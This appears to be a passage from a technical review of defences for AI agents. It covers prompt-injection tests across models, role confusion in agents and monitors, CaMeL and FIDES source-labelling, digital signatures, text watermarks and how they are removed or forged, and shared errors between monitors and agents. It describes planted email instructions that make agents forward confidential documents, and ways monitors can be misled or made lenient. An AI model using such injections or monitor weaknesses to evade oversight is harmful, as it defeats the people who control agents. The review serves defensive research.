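Newer models have not clearly improved at handling text that passes for a user's message. Edelman and colleagues tested six closed models with injections that combined misleading content and misleading structure. Models refuse some tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers also measured how often each model did the same tasks for the real user.

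| Model | Did the task for the real user | Did the task when it was in a tool result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

A ratio of 100% means that the model obeyed the tool result as readily as the user. Opus 5's ratio was 4 points above that, which is within the margin of error. But Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, so a newer version isn't necessarily safer.

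These attacks were strong, and the conditions favored the attacker because the tool results reached the model without the filtering that some real tools apply. With the test's default formatting, the attack did not work on Opus 5, although GPT-5.4's ratio was still 87%. In another common format, Opus 5's ratio was 84%. So how software formats a tool result can matter as much as the choice of model.

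### What training can fix

Edelman and colleagues suspect that training against known attacks often replaces one weak rule with another. They trained a tiny model in stages that imitate a real model's training. After learning to hold conversations, it judged roles by content and ignored misleading structure. Further training against misleading content fixed its vulnerability to that content, but the model then relied on structure and could be misled by it.

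A larger model showed the same lack of transfer. Before training, Qwen3.5 27B failed completely on both kinds of cue. Training against either kind worked very well on new examples of that kind. But training against misleading structure didn't help at all with misleading content, and training against misleading content raised accuracy only to 36.2%, and only on a few kinds of misleading structure. Guo and colleagues' training did carry over to new tests, which shows that transfer is possible, but those tests measured whether the model obeyed the right instruction, not how it identified the source.

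Some researchers want to change the model's design instead. Wu and colleagues add a role signal to every token, so the model doesn't have to rely on a tag from many pages earlier. Su and colleagues give each role a separate stream of text. Edelman and colleagues note that both groups report better resistance, but that neither has tested its design against the kind of misleading structure used in the Edelman experiments.

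Role probes can also detect injections. The software that runs a model always has a record of each message's true role, so it can flag any part of a tool result that the probe classifies as coming from the user. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, and these probes separated injections from clean text almost perfectly, even with false alarms limited to 1%. Asking the model who was speaking was far less secure, because attackers who expected the question could almost entirely avoid detection.

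Gupta and Tembey's lower scores for role probes don't contradict this, because they used an earlier type of probe, measured resemblance to system text, and included many attacks that did not pretend to come from anyone else. Edelman and colleagues' alarm can't catch attacks of that last kind either. It also needs access to activations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have.

### How monitors treat system text

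All these experiments tested models that were carrying out a task or saying who had written a passage. None measured whether a monitor trusts text more when it is labelled as a system message.

The closest evidence suggests that judges give system messages too little weight rather than too much. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) had judges compare responses to conversations in which the system prompt and the user's request conflicted. Most judges did significantly worse than random guessing, because they tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt's rule. A monitor with this tendency would excuse an inbox agent for sharing project details because the manager had asked for them. But the study used genuine system prompts, so it doesn't show how a judge would treat text that only looks like one.

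Monitors may be more exposed to role confusion than agents. An agent receives genuine role tags, but a monitor usually receives the agent's whole transcript inside a single message, where the labels "system", "user" and "tool" are ordinary words. Even a monitor that has learned the secure rule can't apply it to these labels, so it depends on the software that prepared the transcript to label each part correctly.

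The transcript also contains much text that sounds like the monitor's own reasoning and replies. In Ye and colleagues' four models, assistant-style text kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98% even under a tool tag. If a monitor processes an agent's reasoning the same way, it may treat the agent's conclusions partly as its own. This could help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the perspective of the agents whose transcripts it read for METR, though nobody has tested the connection.

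A developer could measure how much a monitor trusts system text by having it score three versions of one transcript. Suppose the inbox agent forwards a project email to a partner company, and the monitor rates the risk at 8 out of 10. In a second version, the real system message permits sharing with that partner, so the score should fall. In a third, the same permission appears only in an incoming email, so the score should stay at 8 or rise. If the score falls to 3 in both the second and third versions, the monitor is responding to the permission's content without checking who gave it.

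## Tracking the source of text outside the model

The software that runs an agent knows which text arrived by email, so it can label that text, and everything made from it, with its source. Ordinary code can then use the label to decide whether to allow an action, and a convincing email can't change the label even if it fools the model.

The best-known system that works this way is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

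### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL builds on an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but never the contents of emails, files or web pages. Another, the reader, processes those contents but can't use tools. When the manager asks the inbox agent for a summary, the planner writes a plan with no forwarding step, so a planted line in an email can't add one.

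Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this design. A planted line can still make the reader return a false value, such as a stranger's address in place of a colleague's. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the stranger.

To close the gap, CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where every value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each value has one label for its sources and another for who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or denies the call.

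### Sending a document to an address in an email

Suppose the manager writes, "Send Priya the project plan. Her new address is in her last email." The planner writes four steps without seeing the email:

1. Fetch Priya's last email.
2. Ask the reader to find Priya's address in it.
3. Fetch the project plan.
4. Send the project plan to that address.

| Value | Source label | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
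| The instruction to send the plan | The manager's request | Yes |
| Priya's email | Email | No |
| The address | Email, through the reader | No |
| The project plan | Company files | Yes |

The address comes from the email, so it inherits the email's label. The policy lets the agent send files to addresses the company already knows, but this one is new. The interpreter therefore stops before step 4 and prompts the manager to approve the address.

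If a planted line had made the reader return a stranger's address, the label would have been the same and the interpreter would have stopped at the same point. The label ensures that someone checks the address before the document is sent, but it doesn't show which address is right, and the check is useless if the manager approves without looking.

### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack software, along with prompt injections. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) found that an undefended agent based on GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the ordinary tasks and obeyed 57.7% of the injections. CaMeL's published figures for the same model are 53.6% and 0%, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. With CaMeL, the median task needed 2.82 times as many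 input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Other reports agree on CaMeL's security but differ on how many tasks agents complete when using it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against CaMeL running on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

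CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used no data policies, so the drop could be larger in real use.

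The strongest models also had less to gain from CaMeL on stored attacks. Without CaMeL, in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 obeyed 36.1% of injections, Fable 5 obeyed 1.5% and GPT-5.5 obeyed none of 949. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because adaptive attackers have had some success against every frontier model in a large separate test.

CaMeL is harder to use for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the protected system solved 31 with its first plan and 62 when it could try five plans. False information on a screen could still steer the agent into the wrong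 branch of a plan, and checks by other models did not reliably prevent this.

### Microsoft's information-flow control

CaMeL applies an older idea from computer security called information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go. Microsoft's system for agents, FIDES, gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, labels can also list everyone who might have written the data. When an agent combines two texts, *x* and *y*, the software combines their labels:

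$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If Priya, Tom and the manager may read the project plan, and Tom, Ana and the manager may read the budget, then only Tom and the manager may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either document counts as a possible writer of the summary.

FIDES can enforce two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

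Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses one step at a time. It hides untrusted results from the planner but can reveal a limited fact, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for an injection, and it lets the agent handle tasks in which the next step depends on an email's contents. But FIDES sends the planner the whole history at every step. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

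Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The counts of successful injections leave out cases that they think the benchmark misjudged.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
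| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policies stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent, and hiding untrusted text mainly helped the agent keep working under them. But Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injections used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. The result shows that the software enforces correct labels, whereas a company would have to decide what to label untrusted without knowing where an attack will come from.

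In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES, previously a research prototype, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The company announced this in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### What a digital signature proves

These labels work only inside the software that maintains them. If a tool or another agent belongs to a different company, the receiver needs some other evidence of where a message came from.

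A digital signature can help identify the source of a message. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message.

A valid signature does not prove that a message is true or safe. Suppose a supplier's agent summarises a web page, copies a planted line into the summary and signs it. The signature is valid, but the summary still contains the planted line. An agent that has obeyed an injected instruction can also sign its messages validly. The signature identifies only the supplier's agent, so the receiver won't learn that the line came from a web page unless the agent labels it and signs the label too.

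Even so, knowing who sent an email can help. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. In the project plan example, the software could trust the address Priya's email came from while treating any address in the body as untrusted.

Work on common standards for agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Shaping the future of AI security*, the paper proposes a demonstration project that would lead to a practical guide. It received more than 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo was due to present the feedback and NIST's next steps at a conference in November (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). A finished guide would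 mainly help companies establish which agent is acting and what it may do, but a monitor also needs to know where each passage in the agent's transcript came from.

### Giving the record to a monitor

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that source labels can disappear when one agent passes text to another. The receiving agent treats the sending agent as its user, so text from a web page can arrive as a trusted instruction. When each agent used CaMeL separately, an average of 0.2% of attacks still succeeded, all because of this loss of labels. Sending untrusted data through a separate channel with its labels attached reduced the rate to zero, but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

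A monitor can lose the labels in the same way if it receives the agent's transcript as one block of text. To prevent this, the software could number each passage and keep a separate record of its source. For the forwarded email, the record might look like this:

| Passage | Source | What the agent had read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule against sharing project details | System message | |
| 2. Request for a summary | Manager | |
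| 3. Request to forward a project email | Email from outside the company | |
| 4. Command to forward the email | Agent | Passages 1, 2 and 3 |

Passage 3 might be written to look like a system message, but the record would still show that it came from an outside email. Even so, role confusion could lead the monitor to rely on the passage's style instead of the record.

A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the final check to software. The monitor would give the number of the passage that authorised the action, and the software would look up its source. If the monitor answered "3", which is an outside email, the software would raise an alarm, because outside emails can't authorise anything. The monitor could still misinterpret a passage, for example by deciding that the manager's request for a summary also covered forwarding, and software can't easily check that kind of judgement.

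*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system with a similar division of work. A separate model receives only the relevant protected records and the agent's proposed output, not the conversation that might have misled the agent, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". Its task is to catch leaks of private data, which is narrower than judging whether an agent's actions are acceptable. None of these studies compared how well a monitor detects misconduct with and without source records.

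### When almost everything is untrusted

The main technical objection is label creep, in which a restrictive label spreads to everything made from the labelled data. Suppose 5% of the manager's emails come from outside the company. A summary of 20 randomly chosen emails has a 64% chance of including at least one outside email, and a summary of 50 has a 92% chance. A summary that includes one is labelled untrusted, and so is any reply or to-do list based on it.

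The spread is hard to avoid because a language model mixes everything in its context. Software can't easily tell which passages influenced an answer, so the safe choice is to assume they all did. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested labels like those in FIDES and found that they raised a warning in 94 of 140 cases where no information had passed from the source to the action. The labels also missed 23 of 40 cases where the data had an indirect influence.

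In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents. Dividing the work among more agents reduced it, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents and connecting agents directly so that messages didn't pass through others. But the number of connections to watch grows quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. No arrangement prevented label creep completely, so the researchers conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels.

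One way to reduce label creep is to estimate which inputs actually affected an output. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep for an agent based on Qwen3 8B, with a miss rate of 3.9%. This replaces a firm guarantee with a probability, which may be a good trade.

Label creep should cause fewer problems in monitoring than in blocking, because a monitor doesn't have to stop every action with an untrusted label. Its record can also list the individual sources instead of reducing them to "untrusted", so a reviewer can see, for example, that a to-do list drew on 19 internal emails and one from a supplier.

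### Who writes the policies

Someone also has to decide what each label permits. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL needs a policy function for every tool, which could lead to duplicated and inconsistent rules in a company with hundreds of tools. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that policies are burdensome to write and maintain, and that people who see too many approval requests may start to accept them all.

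Newer systems are designed to reduce this work. *APPA* (2026) lets developers add labels gradually, so an agent can still use unlabeled tools. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the planner is given the policies and can avoid steps that would break them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it.

CaMeL's policies also check only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes. No single call can show whether the agent will do this, so their extension checks the whole plan before any of it runs.

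Some requests are difficult for any policy based on sources. FIDES failed many of AgentDojo's banking tasks because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. A strict policy blocks such a task, while a looser one gives the file's author the user's authority. The manager might tell the inbox agent to do whatever a supplier asks by email. If the supplier then asks for the confidential project plan, the record will correctly show that the request came from the supplier, but the monitor still has to decide whether the manager meant to allow it.

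## Text watermarks as proof of origin

Unlike the source labels in CaMeL and FIDES, a watermark stays with a text when someone copies it elsewhere. If the inbox agent's covering note turned up on a website, anyone with the right key could test whether the agent's model had probably written it, without seeing the agent's logs. The test counts word choices and ignores the text's quality, whereas quality often misleads models that try to identify their own text.

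### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that marks text while the model writes it. For each new token, the software around the model does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with a key to get a number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
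3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It picks the next token at random, using the adjusted probabilities.

A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write that it has "attached" or "enclosed" a report, and only "attached" is green. With the bonus, it writes "attached" 88% of the time. But if a red word has a 99% probability without the bonus, the agent still writes that word at least 93% of the time with it. The bonus therefore has most of its effect where several words are similarly likely. After a different word, "enclosed" might be the green one, so the text doesn't overuse any particular word.

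The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, *g*, among all *T* tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about a share γ of the time, so the detector measures how far the count is above that:

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose the covering note has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and the detector counts 80 green tokens. An unmarked note would have about 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. So *z* is 30/6.1, or about 4.9, which an unmarked text would reach by chance about once in two million times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when *z* is above 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The note would need at least 75 green tokens to be flagged.

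### SynthID-Text's tournaments

The green-list bonus slightly changes how likely the model is to use each word. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this by using the key only to choose among candidate words the model has already generated. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) calls this method tournament sampling.

The software draws several candidates for the next token from the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It then uses the key and the last four tokens to give every possible token a random score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. In each round, the software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score, and breaks ties at random.

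Suppose the agent is completing "I have ... the report" and the four candidates are "attached", "enclosed", "attached" again and "included".

| Word | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| attached | 0 | 1 |
| enclosed | 1 | 1 |
| included | 1 | 0 |

In round 1, "enclosed" beats one copy of "attached" and "included" beats the other. In round 2, "enclosed" beats "included", so the agent writes "enclosed". Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

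The detector recomputes the scores of each token that the model wrote and averages them over all *m* rounds and *T* tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the number derived from the key and the preceding tokens. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. When two different tokens compete in a round, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, which raises the average. When both candidates are the same token, the winner scores 1 only half the time, so that match adds no evidence. If the model is certain of the next token, both candidates are the same in every match.

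With two candidates in each match, every word's probability, averaged over all possible random scores, stays the same as it was originally. Dathathri and colleagues found no loss of quality in a live test on nearly 20 million responses from Gemini, Google's assistant. The main drawback is that a model's answers to the same request become more alike.

### Where the law requires a mark

European law has recently led companies to mark much more text. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to give their systems' output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before then had until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), so it now covers both old and new systems.

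A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). The law firm Reed Smith describes the code as now formally adequate. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to providing a means of detection (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. United Nations University points out that the code's glossary excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens.

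Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of the same method. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermarks apply worldwide, including in Claude Code and in products that other companies build on Claude. On six of the older models, the watermark may be missing if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are.

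OpenAI has its own watermark, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. An inbox agent built on an OpenAI model may therefore write unmarked text.

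### False alarms

The rate of 3 in 100,000 for the green-list method comes from statistical theory that assumes each token has an independent chance of being green. Repeated phrases break that assumption. If "regards" happens to be green after "kind", a person who ends every message with "kind regards" adds a green token each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. A detector for email would need this precaution because replies often quote the whole earlier conversation.

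Dathathri and colleagues also propose a detector that has no such theory behind it and learns from examples to tell marked text from unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, tests SynthID-Text with a *z*-score rather than this detector, because the detector's results depend on the examples used in training. A detector trained on essays might have a different false-positive rate on business email, and only testing would show this.

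The more texts a detector checks, the lower its false-positive rate needs to be. OpenAI reports its results at a target rate of 1%. At that rate, a company that checked a million emails written by people would get about 10,000 false alarms, compared with about 30 at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold. When Nemecek and colleagues surveyed the deployed systems in September 2026, no company had published how it calibrated its detector.

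### Short and predictable text

Detection rates vary so much with the type of text that a single figure for a watermark means little.

| Text | Watermark | False-positive rate | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-style text, 200 tokens (2023) | Green list | 0.003%, from theory | 98.4% |
| Psychology, 200 tokens (2026) | textGrain | 1% target | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (2026) | textGrain | 1% target | About 95% |
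| Mathematics (2026) | textGrain | 1% target | "Substantially lower" |
| Code from two open models (2026) | SynthID-Text | Not comparable | Near chance |

The formula for *z* shows why length matters. If 40% of the tokens are green, as in the covering note, a 50-token note has a *z* of only 2.4, and a note needs about 134 tokens to pass 4. If the wording is more predictable and only 30% are green, it needs about 1,200.

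The 2023 result looks much better than OpenAI's, even though its false-positive rate is far lower. If we roughly assume that the scores of marked and unmarked texts form bell curves of equal width, OpenAI's 80% would fall to about 20% at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold. The texts were different, but the models and methods probably matter too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to spread probability over fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark.

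The green list gets some of its strength by changing the model's probabilities. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's method, textGrain, combines green lists with an approach that leaves those probabilities intact. The method also gives up some of the watermark's strength to make the model's responses less repetitive. In OpenAI's own comparisons, textGrain still did at least as well as the other methods tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for these comparisons.

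Even with the green list, a watermark is still hard to detect in predictable text. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test, the texts the detector missed were typically ones in which the model had reproduced memorised text. When the researchers left out the most predictable quarter of the texts, the detector caught all the rest.

Code is a more serious problem for monitoring. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection on code was close to chance. The watermark lowered the share of correct programs by three percentage points on one model and did not measurably lower it on the other. It affected the quality of prose no more than an ordinary change in the random numbers used to generate the text. These results give only weak support to the complaint, common after Anthropic's announcement, that watermarks ruin code, and much stronger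 evidence that watermarks are hard to detect there.

### Edited and rewritten text

OpenAI's detection rate dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. Changing a word also makes the words after it harder to check, because the detector uses earlier words to work out which choices the key favoured next. Anthropic expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and it has not published detection rates for either.

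Older results seem more encouraging, but they may reflect much the same weakness as OpenAI's figure for edited text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the AUROC stayed above 0.85 for 200-token texts after other models paraphrased them. If the scores for marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch only about 19% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

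Better engineering can't fully stop a determined attacker from removing a watermark. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the text much worse. The paper proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether a text is still a good answer to the request. The second is that the attacker has a way to alter a text that often keeps it good and can, over many changes, reach the full range of good answers. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues removed three existing text watermarks with only minor loss of quality, and they expect their assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve.

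The proof is about what a determined attacker can do, so it doesn't show that every watermark is useless. Removing a watermark takes time, some skill and often access to another model. Many people who copy AI text have no reason to bother, and some who try may fail. Nemecek and colleagues describe a tool for removing Claude's watermark that got more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

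Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept the impossibility result and propose rules that don't depend on a permanent mark. A provider would get its watermark certified before release, issue signed reports of detection results and regularly recalibrate the detector once it was in use. Recalibration would at least let users know how much to trust a result on the kind of text they have, but it would not help with text that someone had rewritten to remove the mark.

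### Forged marks and altered text

A forged mark could make a person's text look as if a model had written it. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore counts how hard a watermark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability. There is little evidence on how well today's deployed marks meet this requirement. Nemecek and colleagues found that no public tool could test those systems, so outsiders could not measure how often a forgery would pass as genuine.

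A genuine mark can also mislead. Suppose someone changes "Monday" to "Friday" in the 200-token covering note. In the green-list scheme, this removes at most two of the 80 green tokens, so *z* drops from 4.9 to about 4.6 at worst. The detector still flags the note as the model's work, although someone else wrote its most important word. A digital signature would no longer verify after this change, but a watermark that survives light editing has to tolerate it. Making a mark harder to remove can therefore make it worse evidence that a text is unaltered.

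The model may have contributed only the wording of a watermarked text. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, and that the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a stranger asks Claude to translate an email containing a planted instruction, the translation may carry a genuine Claude watermark.

A watermark can also point to the wrong system when a model trained on marked text reproduces the mark in its own writing. Companies often train models on other models' output, so even an unaltered text with a valid mark may come from a different model than the one the key belongs to.

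### Secret and public keys

If the key is secret, only the company and those it approves can check for the watermark. Publishing the key would let anyone check, but in the green-list scheme it would also let anyone work out which words the watermark favours and use that to forge or remove it. Fairoze, Garg and Jha have worked on watermarks that anyone can detect without being able to create them, much as anyone can check a digital signature. This would help against forgery, but someone rewriting a text could still use a public detector to check whether the watermark was gone.

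OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their text watermark detectors. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and for selected businesses that are legally required to check their own Claude output. A developer who wants to use either detector in a monitor may not qualify.

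Secrecy also makes it hard to confirm that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. He used a published test in which a model repeatedly chooses between a few words, and checked whether its preferences shifted consistently with the preceding text. The test found no watermark in any of ten setups with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

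One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a sequence of tokens recurs, to protect the text's quality. Desyatirikov showed on an open model that if the software also counts sequences in the prompt, the watermark stays active but the test can't detect it. He does not know whether Anthropic's software works this way.

A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable 5.1's preferences and little shift in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some versions much more often than others. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 developed nearly the same pattern as Fable, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift, but an open model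 without a watermark produced a shift just as large. The before-and-after change in Sonnet 5 is therefore better evidence of a watermark than the size of the shift. Only Anthropic's detector can determine whether a particular response is watermarked.

Outsiders can't check how a company assigns its keys. A company that gave each customer a separate key could tell which customer's account had produced a text, without adding anything to the text itself. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a person, organisation or conversation, and Nemecek and colleagues note that only an independent audit could confirm this.

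Separate watermark keys could help with monitoring. A company that runs its own open model could give each agent a different key, then test a leaked report against each key to see which agent wrote it. The company would have to weigh this against the privacy of employees who use the agents. Testing a text against 100 keys would also create about 100 chances of a false match.

### What a mark can tell a monitor

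Watermarking works worst on the inbox agent's most dangerous action, forwarding an email, because the agent has almost no freedom in how it writes the command. Comments in a program offer some choice of wording, as Anthropic points out, but the instructions that the computer runs offer much less. An agent could therefore delete files or send out secrets using commands that carry no detectable watermark.

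Even for ordinary prose, a missing watermark is weak evidence that a text did not come from a marked model. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 messages for a watermark, half written by a marked model and half by people, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Model's messages with no mark found | People's messages with no mark found | Model's share of messages with no mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection (200 tokens, unedited) | 100 | 495 | 17% |
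| 17% detection (after editing) | 415 | 495 | 46% |

In the second case, a negative result barely changes the original 50% chance that the model wrote the message. In practice, the model might also come from a company that doesn't mark its text, or the developer might have the wrong company's key. A monitor that treated unmarked text as human-written could mistake another agent's message for an instruction from a person.

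A detected watermark is more informative than a missing one, but it identifies at most the system that probably produced the wording. It can't distinguish the inbox agent's note from a supplier's email if both were written with Claude, because it doesn't identify the conversation the text came from. It also doesn't show whether an action is safe, since an agent that leaks a confidential project writes with the same watermark as one that summarises the morning's emails.

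Telling a monitor that a transcript carries a Claude watermark could make it too lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient towards transcripts that the prompt attributed to Claude, though nobody has tested whether a watermark result has a similar effect. A developer can avoid the risk by having the monitor rate the action first and passing the watermark result only to the people who investigate an alarm.

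A company investigating its own agents would mainly need a watermark for text found outside its systems, such as a passage on a public website that might have come from an agent. Even then, searching its logs may work better. Dathathri and colleagues describe an alternative to watermarking in which a provider stores everything its models generate and searches the record for a match. They warn that this raises privacy concerns and is hard to do at a large scale. But a company that monitors its own agents usually keeps their logs already, and a match there would also show which agent wrote the passage and what it had read beforehand.

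## Choosing a monitor that does not share the agent's errors

A monitor can use a log to see who asked for an action, and a fresh context can keep it from defending the action as its own. But it may still miss a problem if it shares the agent's misunderstandings.

A monitor's errors are independent of the agent's if the monitor is no more likely to miss the agent's bad actions than equally subtle ones by other models. Suppose the inbox agent takes 100 bad actions in a year. A monitor that misses 10% of them lets 10 through, and one that misses 60% lets 60 through. A test on other models' bad actions could still show a 10% miss rate for both monitors.

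### Measuring shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

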